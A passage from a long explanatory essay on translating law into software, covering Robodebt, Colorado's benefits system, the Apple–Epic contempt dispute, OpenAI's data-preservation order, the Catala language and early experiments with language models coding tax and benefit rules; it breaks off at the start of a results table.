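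The government also expected people to disprove the debts. If they did not supply payslips or other evidence, sometimes from years earlier, the government could rely on the averaged figure. In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared a demand against Deanna Amato invalid because the information behind it could not establish that Amato owed the money. In 2021 another judge of that court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

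### Mistake or policy

Robodebt was a translation error in the sense that its program relied on averaged income, which did not satisfy the Act. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began.

In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. A brief to the responsible minister in early 2015 indicated that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not disclose that the scheme depended on averaging or needed legislation. The Commission concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that the minister failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The minister has rejected the findings against him. In 2018 an outside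 law firm also gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised.

The government therefore had the correct interpretation, but officials left it out of the specification. Programmers and frontline staff may not have known this, and the specification could have looked sound to them. Pairing a lawyer with a programmer, as in the bankruptcy experiment, would not have fixed the scheme, because the departments already had the legal advice. The proposal's large promised savings depended on averaging, so correcting the formula would have meant giving up most of the policy. Colorado's officials had nothing comparable to lose by giving cancer patients Medicaid without an unlawful income test.

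The Commission's findings also make it harder to blame Robodebt on computers. A clerk with a calculator could have averaged the same earnings and produced the same false debt. Staff had used averaging before the scheme, but generally after other inquiries, such as asking an employer for details. Automation removed most of that checking and let the government send far more demands.

### Why the errors lasted

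Washington's formula escaped notice partly because it favoured the prisoners it affected. Most people harmed by these benefit systems had good reason to complain, but many could not have known they had a case. A parent who gets a letter about an unreturned form will probably think the family lost its cover by missing a deadline. To object, the parent would have to know the child never needed the form. In Australia, people had to remember what they earned in particular fortnights and understand why an annual total could not prove a debt.

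Official notices were often little help. CBMS could show a user "Eligibility Denied" without the reason, and one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision (an audit trail), so caseworkers could not reconstruct what had happened.

Newer systems may be even harder to inspect. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Citron could at least list Colorado's mistakes because programmers had written the rules down and recorded their corrections.

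Human review did not reliably catch the errors either. Caseworkers approved CBMS's results before they took effect, but automation bias makes this a weak check. Citron expects the officials who hear appeals to have the same bias. A claimant could try to overcome it by hiring an expert to examine the code, but American courts weigh the cost of extra procedures against their likely benefit, and Citron thinks the courts would usually find an expert too expensive for one person's claim.

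Citron objects that this calculation counts the whole cost of finding a software error but only a tiny part of the benefit. Hiring a $40,000 expert looks absurd when the claimant has lost $2,000. But if the same line of code has taken $2,000 from each of 1,000 people, finding it is worth $2 million, and correcting it for future claimants costs almost nothing more. The argument depends on the agency changing the code after it loses.

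From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled in some cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite them. The government did not appeal these rulings to the next level, where decisions were public, and it kept using averaging against everyone else until late 2019.

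## Court orders to software companies

The Australian government could keep averaging incomes because each tribunal ruling decided only one person's debt. An *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is harder to ignore because a judge can hold anyone who disobeys it in contempt of court. When a judge addresses an injunction to a software company, the company's managers, lawyers and designers turn it into screens, links and fees. They may lose a great deal of money if they carry it out well.

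### Specific terms and fair notice

In United States federal courts, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to give reasons, "state its terms specifically" and "describe in reasonable detail" the acts it forbids or requires (University of Iowa, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). The injunction may not describe those acts by referring to another document, such as the complaint that began the lawsuit.

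A vague order also makes contempt harder to prove. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), creditors pursued Bradley Taggart for legal fees after a bankruptcy court discharged his debts. The Supreme Court held that a court may find civil contempt only if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. The test is objective, so an honest but unreasonable reading of the order is generally no defence.

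Judges can easily write orders too broadly. One order required a university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams during a lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found it not specific enough for Rule 65(d). For instance, it was unclear whether the university would disobey the order by keeping a team but halving its budget. Orders about software can have the same problem. The Federal Circuit (2022) sent back part of an injunction against the company Topcon because it was unclear whether Topcon could keep using its Harmony platform and a decoder for medical files.

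If a judge lists the forbidden acts one by one, a company can obey every item on the list and still reach the same result by another method.

### What Apple built

Apple requires developers who sell digital goods inside iPhone apps to use its payment system, and usually keeps 30% of the price. It also used to forbid developers to include links or buttons in their apps that led to other ways to pay. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims, but found the ban on links and buttons unfair under California law because it kept customers from making informed choices.

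Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reproduces the main orders and opinions in the case. The September 2021 injunction is one page long and bars Apple from prohibiting developers from including in their apps "buttons, external links, or other calls to action that direct customers to purchasing mechanisms" besides Apple's own.

Appeals delayed the injunction until January 2024, and in the meantime Apple's staff worked out two ways of complying. Under the first, Apple would charge nothing on purchases made through outside links but would restrict where the links could appear and what they could look like. Under the second, it would lift most of these restrictions and charge a 27% commission. Apple estimated that the first would cost it hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in revenue, and the second only tens of millions. It then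 combined the commission from the second with the restrictions from the first.

The commission applied to anything a customer bought on the developer's website within seven days of tapping the link. A developer could show the link only once, away from any page that sold things through Apple, and had to choose from five fixed templates. Apple allowed a "plain button", but its background had to match the page, so it looked like ordinary text. Every tap brought up a full-screen warning. The link also had to be *static*, meaning it always opened the same page and could not log the customer in.

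The effect of combining the two proposals is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose it costs a developer 5% of the price to process a card payment, an invented but plausible figure. Let *b* be the share of customers who give up on the way to the website and buy nothing, which Apple's staff called "breakage". For each dollar of sales that the developer moves out of the app, it keeps:

In-app purchase: $0.70

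Outside link, no commission: (1 − *b*) × $0.95

Outside link, 27% commission: (1 − *b*) × $0.68

Without a commission, the developer gains from the link as long as fewer than about 26% of customers abandon the purchase, since 0.70 / 0.95 is about 0.74. With the commission, the developer loses money even if no customers abandon the purchase, and has nothing left to fund a lower price. Apple's analysts calculated a similar tipping point, although the public version of the ruling redacts the number. They also knew that developers' outside costs exceeded the 3% discount.

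An Apple executive testified that many purchases would fall outside the seven-day window, lowering the effective rate to around 18%. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Apple had relied on this reasoning when it chose the fee. By May 2024, 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use the links, and half of those had not been selling anything inside their apps.

### The wording and the purpose

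Epic Games (2024) asked the judge to enforce the injunction. Apple (2024) replied that the order did not forbid a competitive commission and did not "micromanage" the technical details of links. On this reading, Apple had to stop prohibiting links, which it had done. The 2021 trial decision gave this reading some support, because Gonzalez Rogers had written that Apple could charge developers a commission even without its payment system. The appeals court later held that the passage concerned purchases inside apps.

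In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had wilfully violated the injunction and referred the company and one of its executives to federal prosecutors. That December the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but reversed some of the new restrictions.

| What Apple did | Why it was contempt, on appeal | What the appeals court did with the judge's new restriction |
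|---|---|---|
| Charged 27% | It made links pointless, which amounts to prohibiting them | Reversed the ban on any commission |
| Allowed only "plain buttons" | It broke the letter of the order, which covers "buttons" | Narrowed it |
| Allowed only five templates | It broke the letter, which covers "other calls to action" | Narrowed it |
| Kept links off purchase pages | It defeated the order's purpose | Narrowed it |
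| Showed a full-screen warning | It defeated the order's purpose | Upheld it; Apple may show a neutral message |
| Required static links | It defeated the order's purpose | Upheld it |
| Withdrew discounted rates from video and news apps that used links | The judge had not found this to be a violation | Reversed it and sent the question back |

The judges had two ways to answer Apple's argument about the commission, and one was to read the text more closely. A legal dictionary defines "prohibit" as to "prevent, preclude, or severely hinder", and a fee that leaves no rational developer with a reason to use a link at least severely hinders its use. Similarly, a landlord ordered not to prohibit pets would not be obeying if he charged a million dollars for each cat. A textualist could accept this reasoning.

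They also relied on purpose, holding that a court may look to an injunction's "spirit" when a party adopts a strained literal reading to get round it. The Supreme Court had dealt with a similar manoeuvre in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), in which an employer ordered to obey wage law devised new pay schemes that the order did not mention. The Court held that the omission was no defence, because otherwise the employer could answer each new order with another scheme.

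The Ninth Circuit's opinion does not make clear which argument supports its finding on the commission. In its main discussion, the court relies on the word "prohibit", but in a footnote it concedes that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all" and appeals to the injunction's spirit instead. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Apple (2026) quotes this footnote as proof that the judges needed the "spirit" to reach their result. The argument from the dictionary definition of "prohibit" seems safer on these facts, since Apple's own figures showed that a linked sale would cost developers more than an in-app one. It would be much weaker against a fee of, say, 10%, because "severely hinder" has borderline cases too.

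The opinion also does not settle who bears the risk of an unclear order. Under *Taggart*, a fair doubt protects the defendant. But the Ninth Circuit also quoted *McComb* for the view that a party who takes "a calculated risk" must bear the burden of any uncertainty in the order. The two can be reconciled if a doubt that the defendant went looking for is not a fair one, but that would make the outcome depend on motive, which fits poorly with *Taggart*'s objective test.

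The U.S. Supreme Court has agreed to settle part of this. The question in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a court may find contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction "is silent as to the conduct", or only when the order clearly forbids "the precise conduct at issue". The wording comes from Apple's (2026) petition and assumes that the injunction did not address the conduct. Epic Games (2026) describes the order more broadly, as a ban on stopping developers from steering customers to other ways to pay. Under that description, a prohibitive fee is much easier to count as a violation.

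Epic also argues that Apple loses under the *Taggart* test. Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports Epic's warning that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole".

In August 2026 Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the proceedings in the trial court. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) lists oral argument for 11 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the contempt finding stands, but the Court may reject the legal reasoning behind it.

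### The trouble with a more exact order

Gonzalez Rogers had tried to close the gaps in 2025 with a more exact order. It barred Apple from charging any commission on outside purchases or restricting the style, wording, quantity or position of links. A programmer could have followed the order without legal advice, but the Ninth Circuit found that both prohibitions went too far.

The ban on commissions failed because it exceeded the limits of civil contempt. A judge may use civil contempt to compensate the other side or to pressure a party to obey, and the party must be able to end the sanction by obeying. The original injunction ruled out only prohibitive fees, so a permanent ban on all fees, which Apple could not end by complying, looked more like a punishment.

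Under the ban on design restrictions, developers could have displayed their own link in enormous letters and Apple's payment option in print too small to read. Apple may now stop developers from making their links more prominent than its own, but it must let the links match its own in font, size, quantity and placement.

The Ninth Circuit replaced a clear rule on the fee with a standard. It advised that Apple should recover costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links, and get some compensation for the intellectual property the links use. The advice is not entirely consistent. The judges give a reasonable fee "to ensure security and privacy for users" as an example of what Apple might lawfully charge, but three pages later they recommend that it get no commission for security and privacy features. Whoever has to calculate the fee will need a further ruling on this.

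### Honest and convenient misreadings

A company may choose the most profitable way of obeying an order, so a reading that suits its interests proves little. In *In re King*, prison officials in Washington State misread a ruling without gaining anything by it. To decide whether Apple had made an honest mistake, Gonzalez Rogers compared what Apple argued in court with what its staff had written at the time.

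The evidence was clearest on buttons. A May 2023 presentation recorded that developers had to be able to use buttons, "not just blue HTML links", so Apple's staff had read the order correctly before the company adopted a rule that allowed only text.

The records are mixed on whether Apple thought the ruling allowed a commission. Notes from a meeting three days after the 2021 ruling include the question "is it fine to do?!" but also the remark "Commission is ok under YGR" (the judge's initials). Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the trial and read the 180-page decision, doubted that Apple could charge one. Two finance executives who had neither attended the trial nor read the decision argued for the commission, and Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with them.

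Apple's witnesses said the company had based its commission on a consultants' study dated January 2024, and Alex Roman, a finance executive, testified that Apple had chosen the rate on 16 January. But internal documents showed that Cook and two colleagues had settled on 27% in July 2023. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Roman had lied under oath and that Apple's reliance on the study was a sham.

Apple's explanations also failed to match its conduct elsewhere. It defended static links as a protection for privacy, but for every other purpose it let developers use dynamic links, which can carry information about the user. Apps selling physical goods could send customers to an outside payment page without a warning. One of the warning screen's writers had recommended the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". The judge did not believe the writer's testimony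 that "scary" was a professional term for getting a user's attention.

Evidence like this takes a lot of time and effort to get. Gonzalez Rogers held nine days of hearings and ordered Apple to hand over all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed that lawyer–client privilege protected more than a third of them, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after a magistrate judge reviewed a sample and found most of the claims in it baseless. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that for Apple "delay equaled profits", and the contempt ruling came more than fifteen months after the injunction took effect.

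These records show that Apple expected its links to fail. They do not by themselves show that the injunction covered the commission, because a person who looks for a loophole may find a real one. The Ninth Circuit treated Apple's intent and the injunction's meaning as partly separate questions. It held that good faith can protect a party only if its reading of the order is also reasonable, that Apple's reading was not, and that Apple's bad faith would have ruled out the defence in any case.

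### OpenAI's deleted conversations

Another order led to a dispute over its wording in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying would destroy the evidence by deleting their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice.

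The order concerned evidence in a pending case, and courts generally do not treat such orders as injunctions under Rule 65(d). But OpenAI's engineers still had to implement it in software. Their systems normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, and the engineers had to know where to turn off this deletion.

The passage imposing the duty named no products. OpenAI sold subscriptions to individuals, a version called ChatGPT Enterprise to large organisations, and direct access to its models for use in other companies' software. OpenAI raised the question of Enterprise with Wang, who clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover it.

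OpenAI published its interpretation for the other products in June. It would keep data from the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and from most companies with direct access. It would not keep data from companies whose contracts provided for "zero data retention", because it did not store their prompts and answers in the first place. This interpretation fits the word "log" better than a very literal one, which might count an answer as deleted if it exists for a second and then disappears. It also suited the company and its customers, however.

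Wang's order was clearer about which users it covered and about privacy. OpenAI had to keep the data even if a user had asked for it to be deleted or a privacy law required its deletion. The difficulty here was that OpenAI's duties conflicted, since European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances and an American judge cannot waive that right. OpenAI complied while it challenged the order. One ChatGPT user tried to join the case, calling the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused, pointing out that the order only required a private company to keep certain data for the lawsuit.

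District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. The parties then negotiated, and on 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Its engineers therefore had to resume deleting most new conversations while keeping both sets of data.

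### Asking the court first

OpenAI raised the doubtful point about Enterprise with the judge within two weeks, and it made its other interpretations public, where the publishers could challenge them. This does not prove that OpenAI was more honest than Apple, because it had strong reasons not to evade the order quietly, since destroying evidence can badly damage a company's case.

Apple could also have gone back to the court, since the second paragraph of the 2021 injunction allowed any party to ask for a modification at any time. The appeals gave Apple more than two years to do so before the order took effect. Notes from 2023 show that its staff planned to work out "what we think the judge will accept" and to "start with the minimum". Apple then filed a notice of compliance on the day its plan began. In *McComb*, the Supreme Court had remarked that the employer could have asked the court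 to clarify the order instead of acting on its own view.

Courts cannot answer every such question. In *Taggart*, the justices rejected automatic liability partly because it would drive cautious creditors to seek rulings in advance, which would add cost and delay. A company could also use repeated requests to put off obeying. These objections are weaker for a large software company with a single order to follow, since it can show the judge its screens and fee schedule before release and get a ruling on that exact design. The Ninth Circuit recommended this approach for Apple's new fee, saying Apple should charge nothing on outside purchases until the trial court has approved an amount.

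## Writing code beside the statute in France

A tax office that codes a new statute usually has no court to ask whether its program is correct. Its own lawyers have to check the program, and most lawyers cannot read code. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed a programming language called Catala so that lawyers could do this. Their paper, *Catala*, describes how a lawyer and a programmer copy a statute into a file and write the code for each paragraph directly below it.

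France's income tax program ran to 80,000 lines in a custom language dating from 1990, and its programmers relied on workarounds to keep up with changes in the law, according to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. Contractors who tried to modernise the military payroll, which has 174 different bonuses, worked with so little reference to the rules on military pay that some military spouses received a paycheck of three cents and the state had to scrap the system.

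### General rules and scattered exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and put the exceptions later, sometimes pages away. Programmers usually write the most specific cases first and end with the general rule. To code a statute in an ordinary programming language, a programmer therefore has to collect the exceptions and merge them into one chain of conditions. The lines of the program then no longer correspond to individual paragraphs of the law, so when the legislature amends a paragraph, somebody has to work out which conditions it affected.

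Catala keeps the exceptions separate by using *default logic*, a logic for rules that hold unless something overrides them. Each rule has a list of exceptions, a condition and a result, which the designers write in this order:

⟨ exceptions | condition :– result ⟩

The program checks the exceptions first, and there are four possible outcomes:

1. If no exception applies and the condition is true, the program uses the rule's result.
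2. If no exception applies and the condition is false, the rule gives no value.
3. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses the exception's value and ignores the rule's own condition and result.
4. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

An exception can have exceptions of its own, and the program evaluates them in the same way. The coder states in the source file which rule each exception overrides. An early version of Catala instead compared priorities while the program was running. The designers dropped this approach because it was almost impossible to explain, and they had found no statute that needed it.

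The third outcome can lead a careless coder to make a mistake. Suppose a benefit goes to families with two or more children, and an exception halves it for people with high incomes. If the coder gives the exception only the condition "high income", a high-income couple with no children will get half the benefit. A reader of the English sentence would assume that the exception concerns only families who qualify for the benefit, but the coder has to write that assumption into the code.

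### The sale of a home

The designers demonstrate Catala on section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who worked on the project, had studied how the tax code's rules and exceptions fit together. The table shows five provisions of section 121, slightly simplified, beside their pseudocode.

| Section 121 | Pseudocode |
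|---|---|
| (a) The gain is tax-free if the seller owned the home, and used it as a principal residence, for two of the last five years | exclusion = gain, if days owned ≥ 730 and days lived in ≥ 730; otherwise $0 |
| (b)(1) The tax-free amount "shall not exceed $250,000" | limit = $250,000 |
| (b)(2)(A) The limit is $500,000 for some joint returns | *exception to limit:* if the return is joint, either spouse passes the ownership test, both pass the residence test and neither has used the exclusion in the past two years, limit = $500,000 |
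| (b)(3) Sellers can use the exclusion only once every two years | *exception to exclusion:* if the seller has used it in the past two years, exclusion = $0 |
| (b)(4) The limit is $500,000 for some surviving spouses | *exception to limit:* if the seller is unmarried, the seller's spouse died no more than two years before the sale and the couple met the conditions of (2)(A) just before the death, limit = $500,000 |

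The tax-free amount is the smaller of the exclusion and the limit. For example, a couple files a joint return and makes a gain of $400,000. If they meet all the conditions in (b)(2)(A), one exception sets the limit at $500,000, so they owe no tax on the gain.

If one of them moved in only a year before the sale, that exception does not apply. Under (b)(2)(B), their limit is then the sum of the limits each would have had if they had never married. The program runs the single-person calculation for each spouse and gets $250,000 for one and nothing for the other, so $150,000 of the gain is taxable.

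If a coder forgot to mark the $500,000 rule as an exception, two rules would set the same limit. An ordinary program might silently use whichever rule came first, but Catala stops. Its designers say such a conflict means that either the programmer has made a mistake or the law has a serious flaw.

Some conflicts are less serious because both exceptions give the same result. Someone whose spouse died in March and who sells the home in October can usually file a joint return for that year, and may meet the conditions of both (b)(2)(A) and (b)(4). Both provisions set the limit at $500,000, so a lawyer would see no problem. But if the coder has written them as two separate exceptions, the program will stop under the 2021 design, because the program counts the exceptions that apply without comparing their results. The coder can fix this by making one an exception to the other, but only if someone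 thinks of the case first.

### A lawyer and a programmer at one screen

According to OCaml's *package catala*, the work begins with collecting every text that affects the calculation, including executive orders and earlier cases. The lawyer and the programmer next list the people, dates and amounts that are implicit in the law. Section 121, for instance, depends on when the seller owned the home and when they lived in it, but it doesn't list the facts a program would need. They then go through the text paragraph by paragraph, and the programmer writes the code while the lawyer explains the law and checks the result.

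Writing code beside the statute forces the coders to answer questions that a reader could skip. The statute requires "2 years or more" but does not give a number of days. A tax regulation counts a year as 365 days, so the code uses 730, although two calendar years that include a leap year have 731. The two years of ownership also need not be the same as the two years of residence, and the coders made this explicit by recording the periods in separate lists.

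Lawsky teaches section 121 every year, but she and Protzenko still spent hours on one detail of it, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Protzenko recalls her saying, "Gosh, I thought I knew this text well." He also points out that the law does not specify how to round to whole cents, which every program has to do.

When the pair try the code on an invented taxpayer, Catala can list each rule it applied and the statutory passage behind that rule, so a lawyer can see which paragraph produced a wrong answer. With Catala, the document the lawyer reads is also the program, whereas the mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment lost information when the law student passed outlines and flowcharts to the programmer.

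The designers expect lawyers to read Catala, but not to write it. They tested this on 18 French law graduates with no programming experience. The graduates had a short introduction, then ten minutes with the code for the first paragraph of section 121. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven of them said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required.

However, the designers had planted a bug by swapping a "greater than or equal to" sign and a "less than or equal to" sign, and only two of those seven spotted it. The designers call this very encouraging after a two-hour session, and the students were reading unfamiliar American law. But the other five were ready to certify a program with a serious fault. In the residence test, for example, a reversed comparison would deny the exclusion to someone who had lived in the home for four years and grant it to someone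 who had lived there for a month. The study is therefore better evidence that lawyers find the layout comfortable than that they can catch mistakes in the code.

### What the proof covers

Agencies cannot easily replace all their old software, so Catala's compiler translates programs into ordinary programming languages. A mistake in this translation could change people's taxes even if the Catala code was right. The most delicate part of the translation replaces default logic with the error-handling commands that ordinary languages already have. The designers ruled out mistakes in this part using F*, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

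The compiler's designers proved that a program gives the same value before and after this step. The proof took about a month of one person's work and 3,500 lines of code. It was worth doing because they discovered that the first version of their theorem was false and had to prove a different one. The proof does not cover the compiler's earlier steps or every feature of the language. The working compiler contains its own version of the proved code, about 100 lines long, which the designers checked against the proved version.

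Even a complete proof of the compiler would not show that the programmers had read the statute correctly. If Washington's prison department had written its wrong formula in Catala, a correct compiler would have preserved the error. The layout could have helped more, because someone who saw the *King* opinion beside the code would have had a fair chance of noticing that the code did not subtract the days spent in jail.

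*CUTECat* (2024) acknowledges that Catala programs can contain bugs despite pair programming, and proposes a tool that looks for them automatically. The tool uses *concolic execution*, which runs the program on one set of facts, records the conditions that determined the path through the code, and calculates new facts that would lead down a different path. This search can find a household for which two exceptions conflict, because the program stops with an error. It cannot detect a misreading of the statute, because a program based on one runs without an error.

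### Family benefits

The designers also coded the whole calculation of France's family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. They compared their program's results with the official online simulator's and found no differences. The simulator did not handle children in the care of social services, so the designers could not test that case.

They then read the simulator's source code, published as part of the OpenFisca project, and found a mistake that the tests had missed. Under article L755-12, the income cap on family benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca applied the cap to them, and its maintainers corrected the code after the designers reported the problem.

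The designers call this a bug in the official implementation of the benefits. But the simulator only gives estimates, and the national family benefits fund, CNAF, makes its payments with a different program, so the discovery does not show that any family was underpaid. Comparing a few results is a weak check, because an error that affects only well-off, one-child families overseas will not show up unless someone tests such a family. The coders knew to test one because they had read every article.

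### Choices nobody noticed in housing benefits

Housing benefits were a harder test. CNAF pays about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients, using six methods of calculation and many special cases. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) set out to compare the fund's software with the law. The fund had published the code of its main program, CRISTAL, but they found it unreadable, and the code of a newer program was not public. They therefore wrote their own version from the legal texts and interviewed ten officials in the ministries responsible for the rules.

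The researchers found several choices that programmers had apparently made without discussion. The application form asked for a date of conception, which is medical information, probably to make the calculation easier. It also simplified the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people. In a borderline case between two kinds of housing benefit, a result that favoured the claimant may have gone unnoticed. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article about the same project, groups such choices as imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The researchers could not read the fund's code, so they had to infer the programmers' reasons.

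The law contained mistakes too. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another table of figures was missing. The ministries corrected both in July 2022 after someone reported them. Courts would treat the wrong amount as a scrivener's error, but a coder who copied the order faithfully would have used a figure almost eight times too high. *Rules, Computation and Politics* treats errors like these as a normal part of administrative work.

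The interviews also showed that the software influenced the law. Engineers in the housing ministry, not lawyers, write the rules for the calculation. If CNAF tells them that it cannot program a rule, they rewrite the rule. The ministries that supervise the fund have no access to its source code and could not assess it even if they did. They set targets for improving the software, but the fund itself proposes them. Officials therefore cannot tell whether a rule is impossible to code or only inconvenient.

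Merigoux and colleagues built a simulator for these officials from their Catala program. It explains each step of a calculation and links that step to the relevant legal text. They hoped it would make the ministries less dependent on what the fund told them.

### The labour involved and official use

The housing project covered 106 pages of law and produced 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours working together, and the team spent another 120 hours on legal research and other programming. If the shared hours are counted once for each person, the work took about two hours per page. That is little time for benefits worth €18 billion a year, but the researchers were experts in their own programming language and did not have to run the program as a public service. An agency would also have to train its staff, connect the program to its case files and update the code whenever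 the law changed.

Coding Section 121 went more slowly. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15 percent of it, though that included the most complicated exceptions. From this, the designers estimated that a small team could program the entire US tax code within a few years. That is a lot to conclude from part of one section, even one that a lawyer on the project considered among the hardest in the code.

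As of March 2026, official use of Catala in France consisted of two proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax authority, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). The team had earlier hoped that Catala would run parts of the income tax calculation within a few years. A proof of concept can show that the language handles the rules, but not how well an agency's own staff would maintain the code.

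The university also says that Catala matches the legislator's intent to the software "without distortion or approximation". This is an overstatement, because the lawyer in the pair may still misread the text.

Vague terms also remain outside the program. Section 121 applies only to a "principal residence", and the Catala version takes the periods when the home qualified as one as input. For someone who divides the year between two homes, whether the home qualified may be the only difficult question, and a person has to answer it before the program can run. The same would be true of "undue hardship" in bankruptcy law.

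Catala suits laws that set out a calculation. Merigoux contrasts these with laws that only restrict the result. For example, French law requires each university to admit a minimum share of students with state scholarships, but does not specify how to choose them. Such a law contains no sequence of steps for a lawyer and a programmer to transcribe. Somebody has to design a selection procedure that satisfies it, and the designer makes many decisions that the legislature did not.

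### One interpretation of the law

Researchers at COHUBICOL, a European project on law and computing, welcome some uses of coded rules, such as finding logical faults in a draft statute, but are warier of programs that enforce the law or advise people on what it means. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, argues that a coded rule is only one interpretation of the law, however carefully its makers check it. People can argue about a written rule before anyone applies it to them, and a court can adapt it to circumstances its drafters did not foresee. A program applies its makers' interpretation immediately, and many of the people affected will not realise that there was another. Diver worries that an outdated program is "never listening", whereas lawyers sometimes describe a statute as "always speaking" because courts keep applying it to new situations.

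Diver is also suspicious of code that resembles legal English. Readers may mistake it for the law itself, or come to think that anything they cannot express in it does not belong in the law. It might therefore be better for coded rules to look technical. Catala's design conflicts with this, since lawyers helped choose its keywords so that other lawyers could read it. The five law graduates certified the faulty code, which gives the worry some support, though they might have trusted unreadable code just as much if an expert had vouched for it.

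If a legislature made the code itself the official law, a judge who found a gap in it would write a judgment in ordinary language, and a programmer, probably a government employee, would have to interpret the judgment and change the code. This happened after *King*, with bad results, even though that statute was ordinary text. Diver concludes that coded rules should never have legal force. Catala's designers want their code to become a standard translation of the law. They do not ask for it to have legal force, but officials may in practice treat a standard translation as the law.

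Supporters of Catala can reply that agencies already impose one interpretation on everyone, and that it is harder to see than one written in Catala. A French family that applies for housing benefit gets the interpretation coded into CRISTAL, which even the ministries that wrote the rules cannot check. Lawsky similarly argues that American tax programs such as TurboTax encode the government's forms, and that the officials who design those forms have already decided what unclear provisions mean. Diver fears that a formal language will gradually limit policy to what it can express, but French officials were already rewriting rules to suit CNAF's software before anyone offered them Catala.

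Merigoux does not deny that legal software narrows the law to a single interpretation. He considers letting users add their own interpretations as code as one remedy. Such a system would have to treat interpretations as user-supplied data, and the statute would remain just as ambiguous. Publishing the code beside the law is a more modest remedy. It lets a claimant's lawyer find the line of code that led to a refusal and argue that it misstates the paragraph of the statute above it.

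This reply is convincing where software already makes the decisions, but much weaker where officials still make them, because a tool that makes coding easier may encourage governments to automate those decisions too. Diver cites a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. The report found that the online system departed from the legislation and did not allow workarounds that staff might have used to help claimants, such as accepting a claim early when fairness required it. According to the report, better design could have avoided some of these problems.

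Diver accepts that coded rules can help people understand their legal position if the program makes clear that its answer is not binding. Such a disclaimer would suit a simulator like the one for French family benefits, but it would not help with CRISTAL, whose answers determine what people are paid.

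## Language models as coders and readers of rules

Turning France's housing benefit law into code took about two hours of expert work per page. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can replace the programmer and write a first draft of such code far faster. It can also read a rule in English and apply it directly, without code, which used to require an official or a judge. Anthropic and OpenAI govern much of their models' behaviour this way.

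The first serious attempts to code benefit rules with language models had modest results. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments with GPT-4o and two chatbots on food stamp and Medicaid rules in seven American states. When the researchers asked who qualified for a programme, the answers scored 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only 2 out of 5 for completeness. An applicant could easily trust such an answer, because nothing in it shows that a condition is missing. The researchers concluded that models could help write eligibility code if the logic was simple and people checked the result.

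### Tax forms, one cell at a time

By autumn 2026 the best models were much better at this. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had seven models turn American federal and state tax forms into programs, using each form's official instructions.

A tax form is already divided into cells, and most cells have their own instruction. The researchers' system creates an empty function for each computed cell, and the model fills it in. One cell on the 2025 federal return, for example, limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most people the limit is $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct at most $25,000.

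The system then runs the program on a few sample returns and compares every cell with the expected figure. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that cell and the system runs the samples again. Han and colleagues compared this with ordinary debugging, in which the model is given the test results and can revise any part of the program. They scored the finished programs on returns that accountants had written for a separate benchmark. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns on which every cell was right.

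| Model | Filled in the returns itself, with web search | Wrote a program in one pass | After ordinary debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
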